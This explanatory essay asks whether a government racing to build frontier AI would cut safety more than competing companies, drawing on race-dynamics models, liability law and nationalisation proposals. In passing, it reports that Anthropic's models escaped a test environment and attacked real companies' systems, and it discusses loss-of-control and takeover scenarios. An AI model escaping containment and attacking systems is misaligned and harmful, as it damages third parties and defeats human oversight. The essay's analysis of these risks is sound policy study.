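# Would a government racing to build advanced AI cut safety more than competing companies do?

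## What is the difference between a state-led and a corporate AI race?

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which the value of being first tempts each side to trade care for speed. In a corporate race, the competitors are privately owned developers who want customers, capital and the technical lead. In a state-led race, a government sets the goal and the pace to gain an advantage over other states. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built most of today's leading systems. Since 2024, some officials, executives and commentators have argued that the state will or should take over this work, and several of them give safety as a reason. People disagree about whether a government in a race would be more careful than companies.

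The dispute is about safety discipline, which is an organisation's willingness and ability to spend on safety, accept delay, report its failures and stop when the risk is too high. An organisation can have one without the other. A company may want to hold back a product but lack the cash to wait, while a ministry may have all the money it needs but no staff who can interpret the test results.

The systems at issue are frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines them more narrowly as the models trained with the most computing power to date that may also threaten national security. Developers hope these models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then to superintelligence,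 which would do it much better.

The stakes come from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The holder could also be a company. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reported that in 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff a scenario in which self-improving AI gives one developer so much economic power that it stops letting anyone else have computing capacity. But most people who want a government project think of the winner as a country and the prize as military.

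### From private firms to a state project

Who owns an AI developer and who directs it are separate questions. At one extreme, private firms build what they like under light rules. A government can also direct private firms without owning them, for instance by placing orders or blocking exports. According to Inc. Russia, the US government put export restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 because it feared vulnerabilities in the company's Fable model, and Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model. The restrictions did not change who owned Anthropic.

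Governments could also part-own AI companies in various ways. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst writing in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, or outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, describes other proposals, namely golden shares that would give a government a veto when public safety is in danger, non-voting shares whose profits go to citizens, and a larger public role in computing and electricity, following the precedent of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American public power agency. These would affect a race differently, since a golden share would let the state slow a company down, while income from non-voting shares would give the state a reason to want the company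 to grow fast.

In a hybrid programme, the state directs or funds the work and companies carry it out. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter. The US government leads the programme, Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors build the aircraft, and allied governments share the cost. He notes that the programme is notorious for overruns. A mild case already exists in AI. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. In the most state-led version, the state would own the computers and the models outright. People who propose this usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, although companies ran many of its facilities too.

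### Who owns and runs frontier development in late 2026

In the United States, private companies develop advanced AI, and they are attracting more private money. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. It was the first major frontier developer to list, and OpenAI may follow as early as 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Amazon holds close to 11% of the company and Alphabet nearly 10%, both in non-voting stock, according to Financial Express'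 *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Alphabet also owns Google, which competes directly with Anthropic.

The US government has limited but growing control over these firms. It relies mainly on voluntary pre-release checks and on a White House accord in which developers agreed to admit outside evaluators. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation. The Congress elected in November 2026 is more open to it, but Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House.

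Policy has moved furthest on shareholding. By December 2026, the federal government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. No frontier developer is known to be on the list. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to Abdullahi's July article *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic held similar talks. Thierer cites press reports of preliminary talks with both companies, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) denied in its headline that Anthropic had held any. In an October interview with TIME, Trump flatly rejected nationalising the frontier labs but said "I might"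 about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tgcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Stan (2026) also reports the "I might" answer in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

China's frontier developers are also mostly companies. Belfield lists those who can still afford frontier training as the American technology giants, their AI partners "and their Chinese equivalents". Alibaba is a listed company, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Beijing has more ways to steer such firms than Washington does, including state-backed investment funds and a requirement that companies register public chatbots with the internet regulator. Outsiders can't easily judge how much Beijing uses these tools to set the pace of frontier work. A government can lead a race through companies it does not own, so ownership alone doesn't show whether China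 is running a state-led race.

### How a government project became a serious proposal

In part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), "The Project", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading labs would probably merge "voluntarily", and that a joint venture or defence contract would then tie them and the large cloud companies to the state, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. He did not expect soldiers to take over the labs. He pointed out that private companies would still have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one.

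Aschenbrenner argues that such a project is necessary as well as likely. He says startups cannot protect their models from Chinese espionage, and once a model is stolen, safety depends on the thief's precautions. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. Finally, he argues that a developer with a lead can use some of it to pause for a few months and fix a safety problem. Competing firms will not do so unless they coordinate, and he expects at least some of them to disregard safety.

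Aschenbrenner then describes the kind of decision the project would face. Measurements of whether the newest system is under control are ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help, but new intelligence indicates that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He does not say what the government would do, and admits that he is not confident it would cope. The example somewhat weakens his case, because merging the American companies would remove the pressure they put on each other but not the pressure from China, which discourages delay in his scenario.

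The idea reached Congress within months. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme explicitly intended to race to AGI.

In early March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Altman remarked that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Futurism reported his comment alongside a blunter warning from Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, that firms that destroy white-collar jobs and also refuse to work with the military are inviting nationalisation. Altman's remark is weak evidence, because he gave no argument for it and went on running one of the companies that such a project would absorb. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but at the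 end of 2026 the leading labs are still separate, competing companies.

### The public case for and against

In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues for state ownership of AI. Societies do not let companies own nuclear weapons, he writes, and the people who build AI say it may be comparably dangerous. He wrote in the summer of 2026, the week Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked real companies' systems. Daalder says AI companies see the danger but keep going because each fears a less careful rival. He says governments likewise hesitate to restrain AI because they expect that Beijing will not. He wants the European Union to buy Anthropic because of the EU's record on regulation and safety. His argument is for ownership by a cautious state, so it lends little support to a state that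 is trying to win the race.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the US government to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he objects to leaving what he calls a weapon of mass destruction with a few oligarchs, and in a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls this a question of sovereignty. On safety, he objects that the companies set their own tolerance for harm. He attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic that, as he reads it, would let regulators block a model only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry in the national interest. Belfield reads that law more narrowly, as a power to have government orders filled first, and expects strong legal and political opposition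 to expropriation. He wrote in 2024 that buying the companies at market price would cost trillions, and Anthropic's flotation has since supported that estimate.

Thierer rejects both hard and soft nationalisation. He argues that markets find out by trial which ideas work, and that under government ownership, officials would instead choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers general regulation and broad taxes. Most of his argument concerns innovation and freedom, so someone concerned only with preventing catastrophe could accept it and still want a state project.

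An objection more relevant to safety is that a government would be bad at regulating AI companies it owned. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, responds to two economists who had proposed nationalising parts of the industry by arguing that the state would do better as referee than as main player. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the trouble starts when the referee has a personal stake in the teams. He was talking about fair competition, but the concern also applies to safety, because the government would have to decide whether to halt its own risky models.

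Others doubt the nuclear comparison altogether. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. Daalder himself concedes that bombs need rare material and visible factories, while the barriers to advanced AI are falling. Belfield disputes that those barriers are falling, noting that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

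Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties and leaves the question open. The projects are one run by private companies, one run by a single nation, and a partnership of the US government with its allies and the leading firms. He ranks the partnership first on five properties but thinks it is the hardest to bring about. He rates a national project as more legitimate, more secure and safer than a private one, and a private project as less adversarial, more peaceful, less open to misuse and easier to achieve.

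He uses "safe" to mean that nobody deploys the system until rigorous tests have shown it to be safe, and he ranks a national project above a private one on this property. He uses "non-adversarial" to mean free of the race dynamics that lead to shortcuts, and he ranks the national project last on it because other states might respond by racing. Whether a state in a race would cut corners depends on both properties, and his rankings favour the national project on only the first. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the field has reached no consensus.

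### What the comparison depends on

Much of the difference lies in why each would hurry. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times, and a company with bills of that size needs sales soon. Altman told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals. A government has no shareholders to satisfy, but it may believe that coming second means being dominated by the winner. A national project could also end the race between companies while speeding up the one between countries. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who examined whether the West should have one AGI project or several, found the net effect far from obvious.

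Belfield ranks national projects above private ones on safety on the grounds that a company bears only part of the harm from the risks it creates, whereas a state bears all of it. This is plausible for a country as a whole, but less so for the officials who make the decision, since they may have left office before the damage appears and will not bear it themselves.

A state-led project could have fewer legal duties and be less open than a corporate one, since governments often exempt defence work from ordinary rules and keep it secret. Aschenbrenner would put the core researchers in a secure facility, with extreme vetting and constant monitoring. That should make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to learn of accidents. Such knowledge has already proved useful, as Anthropic found its models' break-ins only because it checked its own logs after OpenAI disclosed a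 similar one.

Governments and companies also have different skills. The companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and Belfield doubts that the US government has the capacity to run such a project itself. Aschenbrenner recalls that the committee that preceded the Manhattan Project gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, after months of waiting. But armed forces and space agencies have decades of formal practice in finding hazards, testing equipment and holding a named person responsible for the remaining risk, which young software companies lack. It is uncertain whether those practices would survive a race or work on a technology this unfamiliar.

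## Do states race harder than companies?

A competitor cuts corners when it expects to gain more by getting ahead than it loses by being careless. In mathematical models of this choice, the two quantities that matter most are how far ahead the leader is and how much its rivals would mind losing. A government that pooled its country's AI companies might have a longer lead than any one company has now. But its remaining rivals would be other states, which would probably mind losing much more than companies would. Whether states race harder than companies depends on which of these two differences has the larger effect.

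### A model of teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, its skill at building AI, between 0 and a ceiling µ. The team then chooses its level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

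In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival building safe AI first at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The model leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

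They then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. The ceiling µ matters too. When it is high, differences in skill tend to be too big to overcome by skimping, so teams skimp less. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

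| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information does too. A team that sees a rival close behind has a clearer reason to skimp on safety than one that doesn't know where it stands and so can't tell whether skimping would win it the race. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and they rarely win against many rivals. And when enmity is low and skill matters little (low µ), teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

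Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams as the best way to reduce their number. Nationalisation would do that, but it could also raise enmity among the remaining teams. If two states with an enmity of 1 replaced five firms with an enmity of 0.5, the risk would fall only from 45% to 42% when all teams knew each other's capabilities, but from 44% to 33% when each team knew only its own.

### How much safety a lead can buy

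The comparison is easiest to see with two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the gap between them D, the leader's capability minus the trailing team's. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by setting its own safety slightly below s − D. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − e)s. So the trailing team undercuts the leader when

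s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the gap between the top two teams. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers it as a limiting case of a more general model, and also gives the trailing team's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. At that level, the trailing team's score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took more precautions.

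The lead and the level of safety are in the same units. A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still draw level with a rival that took none. The following cases use invented numbers:

| Race | Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety D/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Two states, same lead | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Two states, one with pooled resources | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

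These inputs are illustrative, and the percentages are not forecasts. The comparison depends on the ratio of D to e. The states in the second row are much more dangerous than the firms because they have the same lead and five times the enmity. The state with pooled resources is as safe as the leading firm because its lead is five times as long. If the firms' enmity were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the leading firm's safety would fall to 0.2, and a state would need only twice the firm's lead to match it.

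Aschenbrenner argues that a national project could use part of its lead to improve safety. In these terms, he is assuming that combining the companies would increase the lead more than nationalisation would increase enmity. The trailing side's enmity matters here because that side decides whether to cut safety to catch up. An American project could therefore be safer if Beijing had less to fear from its victory, even if the project still wanted to win.

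A real developer has both kinds of rival and must stay within the tighter of the two limits. Suppose a leading American company has a domestic competitor 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, which limits the company's safety to 0.5, and a foreign state 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1, which limits it to 0.3. Absorbing the domestic competitor would not help unless it also lengthened the lead over the foreign state. If the foreign state were 0.8 behind, though, the domestic competitor would set the tighter limit, and a merger would raise the limit from 0.5 to 0.8. So people who disagree about how close China is should also disagree about how a merger would affect safety.

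### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, the chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, even a weak team may win by luck, so skimping buys little. When m is very high, the smallest edge settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also qualify the finding about information. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9, it is safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

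Decisiveness depends mainly on how well researchers understand the route to the technology, so it should affect companies and states alike. Another change to the original model should also affect both. It lets the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's, so every team takes less care because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This change fits AI better than the original assumption, since a developer that doesn't win the race can still lose control of a model during a test.

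Emery-Xu and colleagues find one difference between kinds of government. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, on the grounds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy is therefore safer to race against, but it would itself take less care in a race with an autocracy such as China than in one with another democracy such as Britain.

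States have raced on wrong information in the past. In the 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged that belief. When the US government learned the truth in 1961, it had built 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI company can at least try a competitor's released products, but not the models the competitor keeps back.

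*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) disputes the D/e rule's implication that a longer lead is always safer. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and in each period choose whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. A laggard with no real chance of winning holds back. But a hostile laggard that is only moderately behind may risk using a version it does not understand, although it would be more careful if it caught up. Its recklessness can also push the leader to act sooner. Pooling American companies could therefore make China more reckless if the resulting lead were moderate, and less reckless if it were overwhelming.

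Higher enmity never lowers risk in this model, though most other quantities can either raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues note that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might.

Enmity also affects whether safety research helps. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states use the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they hold back. Lowering that chance from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using that version. When enmity is high, states tend to use it anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. If companies are less hostile to one another than states are, safety research may backfire more easily among companies.

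All these models assume that somebody will build the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) asks whether two rational states would race at all. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to give up for safety. Spies, if they could get in, would shorten any lead anyway.

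Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is nevertheless rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. They say a state that puts its own survival first counts Chinese dominance as equal to a loss of control, which is an enmity of 1, so it accepts the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. If enmity were 0.4 and a Chinese project also had a 10% risk of losing control, the expected harm from holding back would be about 9% of the harm from losing control, and waiting would be slightly better.

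They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. That threshold is low because the payoffs make winning alone worth little more than a mutual race, which the people who want to race deny.

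Other work looks for a way out of the race between states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact would be easier to reach if only one side had begun to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking China.

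### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider the same trade-off without equations in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to hurry. They think this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might compete with each other, and because a government could instead regulate several separate projects so that none gained by skimping on safety.

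A merger would also end the competition to look safer. Rival companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson call this a race to the top, and they admit that nobody knows whether it outweighs the race to the bottom. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its models' break-ins, which supports their argument. A single project would have had no other company to learn from, although an independent inspector might have prompted the same discovery.

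The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A single project with all Western computing power should progress faster. Going faster early could reduce racing later, because a longer lead leaves more time to slow down when the systems become dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, and the lead could then stay the same or shrink. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow the American project. China could try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but China would have more reason to try.

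Even with a longer lead, the project might not use it to pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if a government had justified the merger as the way to beat China, it would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment between human-level and superintelligent AI. This is a serious problem for the pooled state in the D/e example, since D/e is only the upper limit on the leader's safety, and the state could choose less. The Manhattan Project offers some precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, note that it went on taking unnecessary risks after it had become apparent that Germany would lose the war. The war with Japan was still going on, so the case is suggestive at best.

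Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would be worse overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would leave fewer independent experts able to expose wrongdoing, and it would tie AI development closely to the president, which would make a coup easier. They are less definite about racing alone. They think a merger would probably intensify the race with China and that regulating several Western projects is feasible, so they expect a merger to do little to reduce the risk that AI escapes human control.

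They say they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to respond, since a merger would then lengthen the American lead and ease the race, or if regulation of separate companies fails. Since they published in 2024, regulatory failure has come to look more likely in the United States, where the president opposes binding rules. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who puts it much higher should give more weight to racing and less to the concentration of power, and could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

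They also argue that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies that compete to sell them. Or several companies could keep developing AI, but a central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable system. Both proposals would give the state control over the dangerous step without making it the only competitor.

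### Are companies less hostile to one another than states?

The D/e example gave firms an enmity of 0.2 and states an enmity of 1. That gap is an assumption, since none of these models measures enmity between real rivals, but there are good reasons for some of it. A company that loses to a competitor in its own country is still protected by the same courts and army, and its staff can find other jobs. Its owners may also profit, as Alphabet would through its Anthropic shares if Anthropic beat Google. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would have similar protection or compensation if it lost to the other.

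State leaders also talk as though the winner will take everything. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But states are more hostile to some rivals than to others. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A race among allied governments could involve less enmity than a bitter fight between companies, but most advocates of a national project are not thinking of a race among allies.

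Companies take risks to stay ahead of one another. Stafford and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which, according to a whistleblower's account in the *Washington Post*, used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content while its market share was declining. They treat this as the same kind of dynamic they model between states. The harm was far short of a catastrophe, so the example is weak evidence of how the company would have behaved if the danger had been much greater.

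Enmity also depends on how much the winner gains. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that even bitter rivals would not cut many corners for a slightly better fighter jet. If AI becomes a profitable product with room for several sellers, companies have little reason to fear coming second. But if a single developer hoarded computing power, as in Altman's scenario, a losing company would be left with almost nothing. Its enmity could then approach that of a losing state, unless its government stepped in to restrain the winner.

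Company leaders also take sides in national rivalries. Rendall and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". An executive who thinks this way may not mind much if another American company wins, but may mind a Chinese victory as much as any general does. Nationalising that executive's company would add very little to its hostility towards China.

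The assumption is weakest for a company that may not survive losing. Enmity is the harm a competitor would suffer from a rival's victory divided by the harm it would suffer from a disaster, so anything that limits its losses in a disaster raises its enmity. If losing the race would bankrupt a company, and the most it could lose by causing a disaster is also bankruptcy, then in financial terms its enmity is 1, the same as the state's. But its managers and staff would also have to live through the disaster, which should lower the company's enmity if they believe a disaster could really happen.

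## Who pays when a company or a state causes a catastrophe?

A company can lose only what it owns. If its AI does more damage than its money and insurance can cover, the victims are not compensated for the rest. Limited liability stops them from claiming it from the shareholders, who can lose only what they paid for their shares. A state that wrecks its own economy suffers the whole loss, which is why Belfield rates a national project as safer than a private one. But the officials who run the project suffer only a small part of that loss, and the victims may have no right to sue.

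### Why firms discount the worst outcomes

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 liability than from a $30,000 one. Such a person may take up an activity too dangerous to be worthwhile, and may take too few precautions while doing it. Shavell's main example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

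In his model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L.

A risk-neutral, uninsured firm with assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. The less it owns, the less care it takes, and if it owns little enough, it takes none.

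This is the result under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under negligence, because taking enough care frees a firm from liability altogether, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely.

### A precaution that costs $20 billion

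Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $50 billion of harm on average, so it is worth the cost to society. But a firm worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the lower risk is worth only $5 billion to the firm, and it doesn't take the precaution. The firm's size is realistic, since Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. A real firm's shares would collapse after a catastrophe, and victims could collect much less than its earlier market value.

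A negligence rule gives the firm a stronger incentive to take the precaution than strict liability does, but not a strong enough one. If a court would count the precaution as part of reasonable care, taking it spares the firm an expected liability of $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). The firm would still decline unless it were worth more than $2 trillion, compared with more than $4 trillion under strict liability.

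A state that bears the whole $10 trillion loss would take the precaution, unless it is also in a race. Suppose the delay from taking the precaution lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points, and winning is worth $5 trillion to the state and $1 trillion to the firm.

| Who decides | Value of lower risk | Price of precaution | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, no race | $5bn | $20bn | $0 | −$15bn |
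| State, no race | $50bn | $20bn | $0 | +$30bn |
| Firm, racing | $5bn | $20bn | $20bn | −$35bn |
| State, racing | $50bn | $20bn | $100bn | −$70bn |

Once they are racing, both decline. The state would still accept if it valued winning at less than $1.5 trillion, but the firm would decline no matter how much it valued winning.

The gap between the firm and the state is smaller for a precaution that takes time but no money, such as a pause before release. The firm would then give up as much as half a percentage point of its chance of winning, and the state as much as one point. How much each would give up depends on the prize divided by the possible loss, which corresponds to enmity in the race models. This ratio is 1 for the firm and 0.5 for the state. If the firm's prize were only $200 billion, its ratio would fall to 0.2 and it would give up as much as 2.5 points, more than the state.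 A firm's limited assets therefore make it less willing to pay for expensive precautions, but it may still be more willing than the state to wait if it has little to gain by winning.

The state in this example counts all the harm, including harm to foreigners. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) puts the American share of world output at 26%. If the damage were spread across countries in proportion to output, and the US government counted only its own share, it would count $2.6 trillion of harm. The precaution would then be worth $13 billion to the government, which would decline to take it even without a race.

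### When the victims sue the state

Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a state only where it has consented. The United States gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be. But the Act's "discretionary function" exception bars claims over decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement, even if the official abused that discretion.

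The fallout cases show how much this exception can cover. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, set off more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued, alleging about 500 deaths and injuries from the fallout. A federal judge tried 24 of their claims as a sample and held the government liable on nine, because it had not fully monitored residents' exposure or given them the information they needed.

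The appeals court reversed all nine. Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, held that Congress had left the AEC to decide how to protect the public, so its safety plans fell within the exception. He thought the government probably could have made better plans, but ruled that this was not enough to make it liable and that any negligence by the AEC was irrelevant. Judge McKay reluctantly agreed with the result. He listed failures that the trial judge had found, including a decision not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern", and wrote that the victims had unfairly borne the burden of the AEC's choices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to LSU's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

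The government was immune even when it had acted in haste. Logan relied on *Dalehite v. United States*, a 1953 Supreme Court case about two shiploads of fertiliser that exploded. The government had rushed to produce the fertiliser to feed Germany, Japan and Korea after the Second World War. The Court treated even the temperature at which the fertiliser was bagged as a discretionary decision, which the government could not be sued over. Uranium miners also lost their claims that federal agencies had failed to set safety standards for the mines or warn them of known dangers, according to ELR's summary of *Begay v. United States* (1985).

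The exception doesn't cover an official who breaks a specific, mandatory rule, because doing so is not an exercise of discretion, so the victims can sue. Another appeals court, in an opinion by Norris, refused to dismiss the claims of 220 former workers at the Nevada site who said that careless testing had injured them. This limit discourages agencies from writing precise safety rules, because they can be liable for breaking them and are better protected if they leave safety to their staff's judgement. Nothing in *Allen* suggests that the AEC left its plans vague for this reason, but lawyers for a state AI project would know the case and could advise the project to keep its safety rules vague.

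After the courts refused to award damages, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. It offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the tests and developed certain cancers, and $100,000 to uranium miners with certain diseases. Claimants did not have to prove negligence. The law came 39 years after the first Nevada test and 16 years after Congress abolished the AEC, so it compensated some victims but could not have made the people who ran the tests more careful. Congress let the programme lapse in 2024 and revived it in 2025 with higher payments for downwinders.

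Even if the victims in *Allen* had won, taxpayers would have paid the damages. Since 1988, federal employees have been personally immune from most negligence suits over their work, so an official who approved a dangerous AI system might lose only their job. Company executives rarely pay damages themselves either, but many hold much of their wealth in the company's shares and would lose a great deal if an equally dangerous system bankrupted it.

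### Making AI companies pay

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that companies should have to bear the risks they now impose on everyone else. He wants strict liability for AI developers and insurance requirements that rise with the danger of their models. A developer that could neither find affordable coverage nor raise enough capital to do without it would not be allowed to deploy.

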